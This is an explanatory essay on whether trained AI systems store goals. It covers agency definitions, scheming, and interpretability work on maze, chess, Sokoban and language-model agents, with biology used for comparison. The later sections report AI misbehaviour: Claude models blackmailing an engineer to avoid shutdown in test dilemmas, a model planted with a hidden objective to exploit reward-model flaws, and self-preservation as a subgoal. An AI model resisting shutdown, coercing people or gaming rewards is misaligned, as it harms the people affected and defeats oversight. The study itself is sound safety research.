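*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way. This definition requires neither a wide basin nor an internal search. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice chooses between two squares, one of which has cheese. The mouse reaches the square it chose 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips to the other, and the cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changed the ice so that the mouse slipped 75 per cent of the time, these probabilities would swap, and a mouse that had time to learn this should start choosing left. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent,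 because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

A thermostat fails this test too. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about this change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished system, because it has stopped adapting.

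The simulated lizard that regrows from one cell would get the same verdict, since only its training could have adjusted to different effects. An embryo would pass the test on its own only if it could cope with a change such as a growth signal that now stopped growth. A language model agent does better than most trained systems. Its weights stay fixed, but it may switch to another command if an error message shows that the first now has a different effect.

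### A separate place for the goal

People also disagree about whether training would ever store an AI's goal separately from the rest of the system. The dispute grew out of worries about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Some discussions of scheming assume that an AI has a general "goal-achieving engine" and a "goal slot" whose contents could change while the engine stayed the same.

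Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2024 that trained networks are unlikely to work this way. A fully replaceable goal is inefficient, because the network has to keep knowledge that is useless for its present task in case the goal changes. Training a whole network for a task also generally works better than assembling one from reusable parts. They think an AI learns many context-dependent habits, and that its "goal" is a convenient summary of them.

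They also argued that an explicit objective inside a system need not be what the whole system pursues. Suppose that a hospital uses a language model to propose plans for an operation, a second network to estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and a program to pick the plan with the lowest estimate. Given enough proposals, the program might pick a plan in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. This plan would probably not be a cunning plot to prevent lawsuits, because the second network has learned only to recognize features of past plans. The planner meets the definition of an optimizer, so the example is a good reason not to predict a system's future behaviour from its internal objective alone. The objective still matters, since replacing the second network would change which plans were picked.

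Critics replied that a system trained as a whole can still develop separate parts, just as organisms have organs even though evolution selected whole organisms. Belrose has described the attack on goal slots as a fallback to the main argument, which was that a large number of possible scheming AIs does not make scheming likely.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* allows for both pictures by distinguishing "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. A clean system would have something like a slot that holds its goal, while a messy one would pursue its goals through a tangle of habits and partial aims. Axolotl limbs are a similar middle case in biology, because their cells store positions but not a whole form.

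### A world model is not a goal

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently capable and general agent must have learned how its environment works. The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and fixed probabilities for what each action does. The agent sees the current state, receives a goal and chooses actions. A goal may be a sequence of up to *n* steps or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

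Anyone who can question such an agent can then work out the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If *P* is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one, the error is at most 0.1 for *n* = 101 and 0.01 for *n* = 10,001.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with unknown probability. A researcher asks the agent to make the door open either at most 60 times in 100 pulls or more than 60 times, and notes which option the agent's first action commits it to. The researcher then repeats this with other numbers. If a near-perfect agent's choice switches at about 70, the probability is about 0.7.

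Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain such a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings, act partly at random, or can handle only a narrower range of goals.

This result is much stronger than the good regulator theorem. But its proof cannot show that the agent has a goal of its own, because the goal comes from outside and changes with each question. Nor does it show that the agent uses the model to plan. The result also does not apply to a planarian, which rebuilds much the same body each time and cannot be asked to produce arbitrary sequences of outcomes.

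### What depends on the difference

Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red, so reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent might go to either, and its past behaviour doesn't show which. If it plans toward an internal objective, it should pursue the one it learned as skilfully as before, even if it is the wrong one. If it has only habits that worked in the old mazes, it may wander.

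If an agent holds its goal in a separate state, researchers might be able to read the goal before the agent encounters a blue door, much as a planarian's voltage pattern might show, before anyone cuts the worm, that it would regenerate with two heads. If the goal exists only as a pattern in behaviour, they have to find it by testing many situations, and they may miss the one that matters. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from systems with mechanisms that store and stabilize information about one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports decoding an approximate goal location from inside a language model agent, although the task supplied that goal.

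The difference also affects how easily developers could correct a bad goal. If the goal were stored separately, they could change it without changing the system's skills. An attacker or an accident could change it too, since reversing one sign might make Flint's robot carry the ball to the top of the valley. If the goal were not stored separately, developers would have to retrain the system and risk changing other behaviour. Retraining can still make quite specific changes if developers have examples of the result they want, as the stretched pictures of fish showed. A language model agent may combine both cases, because anyone can rewrite its instructions, while tendencies from training remain in its weights.

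It is harder to predict whether a system will resist correction, because a stored goal does not produce resistance by itself. A thermostat counteracts an open window but does not stop someone from turning its dial, and a marble rolls back after a push but does not oppose a change to the bowl. To protect its goal, a system would have to represent that someone might change it, predict that the present goal would then go unmet, and act on that prediction. A planner with a stored goal and a good enough world model could do this. Kenton and colleagues mention self-preservation as one of the subgoals that such systems may pursue whatever their final goal is.

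Habits could also produce resistance, for instance if a language model had learned from stories in which machines refuse to let people switch them off. That kind of resistance should appear mostly in situations like those in the stories, and training on different examples might remove it. A planner, by contrast, could invent a form of resistance that nobody had shown it.

### Cells as a model for groups of AI systems

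These questions become harder when AI systems work in teams, because a group may pursue a goal that none of its members has. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) warns that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with its own goals and abilities. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, compared single models with teams on 12 tasks set in an AI consultancy and a software team. Teams of aligned models found more effective solutions than single models but were more misaligned, so aligning each member is not enough to align the group.

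Some researchers base their approach to AI alignment on the body. *Align to flourish*, the mission statement of the AI start-up Softmax, proposes "organic alignment", in which people and AIs that depend on one another come to share the goal of the whole group's flourishing. The idea is based on how single cells came together to form larger organisms. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes cancer as the typical failure of such an arrangement, in which cells disconnect from the body's signals and organ-level set points and pursue their own survival and reproduction. *From Cancer to AI Alignment* (Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin, 2026) proposes applying the principles of homeostasis to AI.

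Cancer occurs among cells with nearly identical genes, which suggests that copies of a single AI model might also stop cooperating. The analogy is more useful as a warning than as a guide to alignment. Natural selection acted on whole bodies for hundreds of millions of years, and nothing comparable has selected groups of AI systems for treating people well. Cooperation inside a group also doesn't protect outsiders. A wolf's cells cooperate very well, but the wolf still kills sheep. Softmax would include people in the group, but that protects them only while the AIs depend on them.

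Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Softmax, has said that becoming smarter helps agents stay aligned if they are already in a shared basin of attraction. Researchers could test this by disturbing groups of agents and measuring how often they recover. But a basin that is wide for weak agents may be narrow for stronger ones, which can do more to change the group's rules of interaction.

Which account of tissues is right also affects what designers should copy from bodies. If organ-level set points are stored states, designers could try giving every agent in a team the same readable goal. If they are only the stable results of how cells interact, designers would have to find interaction rules that produce the result they want. This is an inverse problem like the one Lobo and colleagues described for anatomy.

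Another proposal uses active inference, an approach to building agents closely related to the free-energy principle. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) equates an agent's well-being with how well its model of the world, including its preferences, accounts for what happens to it. Being aligned with someone then means fitting that person's model. Such agents also tend to be cautious, because they steer away from outcomes that are improbable under their preferences. The weakness is that one model represents both what people expect and what they want. On a simple reading, a patient who had come to expect constant pain would count as doing well while in pain.

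Active inference agents store goals because their designers build them to do so. The goals are represented by a preference distribution, which gives high probability to the states that the agent should bring about. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) compared four ways of defining this distribution for a navigation task, using hard or soft goals, with or without intermediate goals. Some agents learn their preferences, for example from an expert's behaviour, as *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes, but their designers still provided a place to store them. The success of such agents is therefore no evidence that tissues store targets. Nor would finding a stored target in a planarian show that training had put one in a neural network.

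## Looking for goals inside trained networks

A researcher can copy a trained neural network exactly, record every number it computes, change one of them, and rerun the network from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a planarian. The reading, writing and erasing tests proposed for tissue are therefore much easier to run on networks, and researchers have run versions of all three.

### Cheese in a maze

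Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent that could do equally well in training by seeking doors or by seeking red things. Developers trained a real network with a similar ambiguity, rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes but always putting the cheese near the top-right corner. When they later put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

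In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first tried to predict whether the network would go to the cheese or take the other route. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4 per cent of the time, while a statistical model using three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The network was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after accounting for the length of the path to it.

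They then looked at the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a picture of the maze. About halfway through the network, these form 128 grids called channels, each 16 by 16 and laid out roughly like the maze. In 11 channels, high values followed the cheese as the researchers moved it. The team replaced those channels with the same channels computed for another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place.

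Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value often sent the network toward the matching part of the maze, past the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

These channels represent the location of the cheese, though Mini and colleagues call them goal representations. They resemble the arms of Watt's governor, which represent the engine's present speed. The edit changed where the cheese appeared to be, but did not give the network a different object to seek. When the copied channels placed the cheese far from the top-right corner, the network could ignore it, as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

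The edit also fails the writing test for tissue, which requires the change to last after the treatment ends. The network works from a new picture of the maze at every move and keeps nothing from earlier moves except its weights, so it behaves as before once the researchers stop editing.

### A chess network that looks ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. The full engine uses a separate program to search through possible moves, but the researchers examined only the network, which chooses a move in a single pass. The network might do this by applying rules of thumb to the current board or by computing what would happen next.

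The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. They ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the activations for one square, in one layer, from the second run into the first. When they did this for the square where the player's second move would land, the odds of the correct first move fell by enough, on average, to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any unrelated square would typically have lowered it only to about 37 per cent.

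A probe, a small decoder trained on a network's activations, could also decode that later move with 92 per cent accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play, though this varied greatly with the position.

The network does not always play the move that its look-ahead finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, it would have chosen the correct move at an intermediate layer but chose a different one at the end. The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these positions. In 87 per cent of them the correct move was a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network played a quiet move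 instead. Yet a second output of the network, which estimates the chance of winning, favoured the correct move in 97 per cent of cases.

When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from cautious play, the network recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions. The same push might well make the network play worse in ordinary positions, where caution is sensible. But the result supports Belrose and Pope's warning about predicting a whole system from one part of it. Anyone who had found the look-ahead and assumed it determined the network's moves would have been wrong in all these puzzles.

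### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Several groups have studied a type of network that learns to play Sokoban well from rewards alone, without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure. Unlike the maze network, it carries activations over from one move to the next.

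In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a box would later leave each square and in which direction. Other probes predicted the player's steps. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square. These probes did far better than others given the board itself, so the network had already done most of the computation needed for the predictions.

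The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The routes grew from both ends, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate.

To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers then added the probes' weights to its activations, to mark the short route as one it would never take and the start of the long route as its next direction. When they did this in the last layer, the player walked the long way in 98.8 per cent of levels. When the choice was about where to push a box, the method worked in 80.6 per cent. Adding random numbers of similar size worked in 27.8 per cent of the walking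 levels and 4.1 per cent of the box levels, although the first figure varied greatly between sets of random numbers.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan without probes in another network of the same design. They identified 59 of its 96 channels as "path channels". A high value at a square in one of these channels usually means a box or the player will leave the square in a particular direction.

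In another test, they wiped at each step what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board and its other channels. This cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels does not explain the difference, because wiping a random 37 of them still cut the rate by 41.3 per cent.

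Connections between the channels build the plan by extending each path a few squares at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and delete it. When two routes compete, each suppresses the other until one remains, much as in the two-gene switch. Knowing which connections extended the paths, the researchers strengthened them by a factor of 1.4. The network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, then solved a 40-by-40 level.

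### A plan is not a goal

A goal is the outcome a system chooses plans to reach, and a plan is one way of reaching it. The players that Bush and colleagues redirected took a longer route but still solved the level by getting every box onto a target. The edits changed the plan, not the goal. To show that an edit had changed the goal, researchers would have to make the network push boxes somewhere else and find its own routes there.

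Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. They have good evidence that it searches. As evidence of an objective, they point out that the path channels behave partly like scores, since targets raise their values and obstacles lower them.

These scores differ from the reward used in training. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1 units, which favored short paths, and the network usually takes them. But its path channels contain no measure of length. Paths grow at a limited speed, so the shorter one usually connects to its target first and then suppresses the other. The researchers exploited this to make the network take the longer of two paths.

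The preference for short paths thus results from the dynamics, like the level *a*/*k* at which a substance settles in a cell. The preference for targets is closer to a stored goal, because some channels mark where the targets are. But those channels again hold locations, and the tendency to take boxes there lies in the connections that start paths at targets. A direct test would change only those connections, so that paths started from another kind of square. If the rest of the network then planned good routes to the new squares, the network would have something like a replaceable goal.

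### Goals in language models

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compares what OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B does with what its activations contain. The model had to reach a goal square in mazes described in text. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. They suspect it had learned from games that keys are worth having.

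Even in the largest mazes, a probe could place the goal within two squares of its true position on average. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map of the maze had been accurate. Some failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been errors about where things were. But this figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a maze often allows two equally good moves out of four, so even an unrelated map would make some wrong moves look right.

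Measuring behaviour alone would not have revealed this possibility, because a behavioural score does not distinguish a model that is confused about the maze from one that is pursuing something else.

In both the maze and the text, researchers told the model what to reach. Auditing a model for a goal it was not told to pursue is harder. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere built a test case by training a language model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws, and it also began to exploit others that it had only read about.

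Four teams who did not know this looked for the hidden objective, and three found it. They searched the training data, analyzed the model's activations, and held conversations designed to make the model reveal the objective. The team that failed could converse with the model but had no access to its weights or training data. The result is encouraging for audits by people with full access. However, the researchers had planted the objective using documents that described the flaws, so the training data contained unusually good clues, which might be absent if an objective arose by accident.

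### Local habits or one general goal

The planted objective generalised from rewarded behaviours to unrewarded ones, as a general goal should. Other training has generalised much less. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude models sometimes behaved badly, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well lowered its rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1 per cent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

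Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on conversations in which an AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma. This worked as well on the original test with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the model did better on a broader audit. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19 per cent.

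Something the model learned from giving advice evidently affected how it acted, which is hard to explain if it had learned only a separate habit for each situation. It could have learned a general aim, but it could also have been a way of reasoning that it now used in more places, or a broader idea of how the Claude character behaves.

Some evidence supports the last of these. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a dilemma when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After training on documents about the constitution, models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the gap remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5. If a single goal governed everything a model did, its behavior should not depend on which name is used.

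Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing their Model Spec, a statement of intended behaviour, before the usual alignment training. Two models could learn different values from identical alignment training if the earlier documents differed. Examples of good behaviour evidently don't determine the underlying values, just as training with cheese in the corner didn't determine whether a network would learn to seek cheese or corners.

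These effects do not always last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned in situations similar to those in the documents, but that the effect tended to disappear after the model trained on reasoning. Training on documents about aligned AI made no substantial difference on more realistic tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived further reinforcement learning, but that training was also meant to make the model harmless, which is an easier test than training for an unrelated skill.

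Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Together with the maze network's two destinations and the chess network's misplaced caution, this fits the view that networks have many dispositions, some broader than others, better than the view that they have one general goal. The planted objective and the advice experiment are reasons not to assume every disposition is narrow.

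A tendency that appears in a thousand situations might still depend on either one editable state or thousands of connections, just as equifinality can result from either a stored target or a wide basin of attraction. Kutasov and colleagues measured behaviour after different kinds of training, which does not show how a model stores a disposition. To find out what had changed, researchers would have to locate the difference inside the model and alter it without retraining.

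### Where the comparison with tissue fails

Engineers know the objective they used to train a network. For example, they can look up the 0.1 penalty for each step in Sokoban and see that the path channels do not represent it. Biologists have no such record for natural selection. But knowing the training objective can also mislead engineers about what a network has learned. The maze network was rewarded for reaching cheese, but it also learned to go to the corner.

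Moreover, the input in most of these experiments specified the target: the cheese in the maze, the targets in Sokoban, and a description of the goal for the language model. A planarian fragment regrows a head without any such input. The nearest equivalent in a network would be a goal that persisted in its weights or activations and guided it when nothing in the input specified that goal. The maze network's tendency to visit an empty corner is closer to this than its cheese channels are.

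Another weakness of decoding is that a probe can find information the network does not use. Suppose one activation determines the next move, with 1 for left and −1 for right. A second activation always equals the first but affects nothing. A probe could predict the move from either. If it put equal weight on both, and its weights were then added to the network's activations, half of what was added would go to the second activation and have no effect.

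Taufeeque and colleagues think this happened to earlier probes of the Sokoban network, which relied partly on channels that merely varied along with the plan. When they tried to change the player's next move, edits based on the probes for the player's path worked in 20.7 per cent of cases, while direct edits to the matching path channels worked in 53.2 per cent. For box movements, the rates were much closer, at 82.5 per cent for probe-based edits and 86.3 per cent for direct edits.

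A failed edit also proves little, because the network may hold the same information in several places. Swapping the language model's activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probe had read the maze, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers swapped activations in every layer at once, either at the description of the maze or just before the model's answer.

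A voltage dye in a planarian has the same limits as a probe on a trained network, and biologists cannot check the dye's readings by copying the worm and changing one cell at a time.

To train a probe, researchers also need to know what to look for. They trained the maze probes on thousands of examples in which they already knew where the goal was, but nobody has a set of labelled examples of a goal that a model acquired by accident. Lindsey reports that newer Claude models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves researchers less text that could hint at what to look for.
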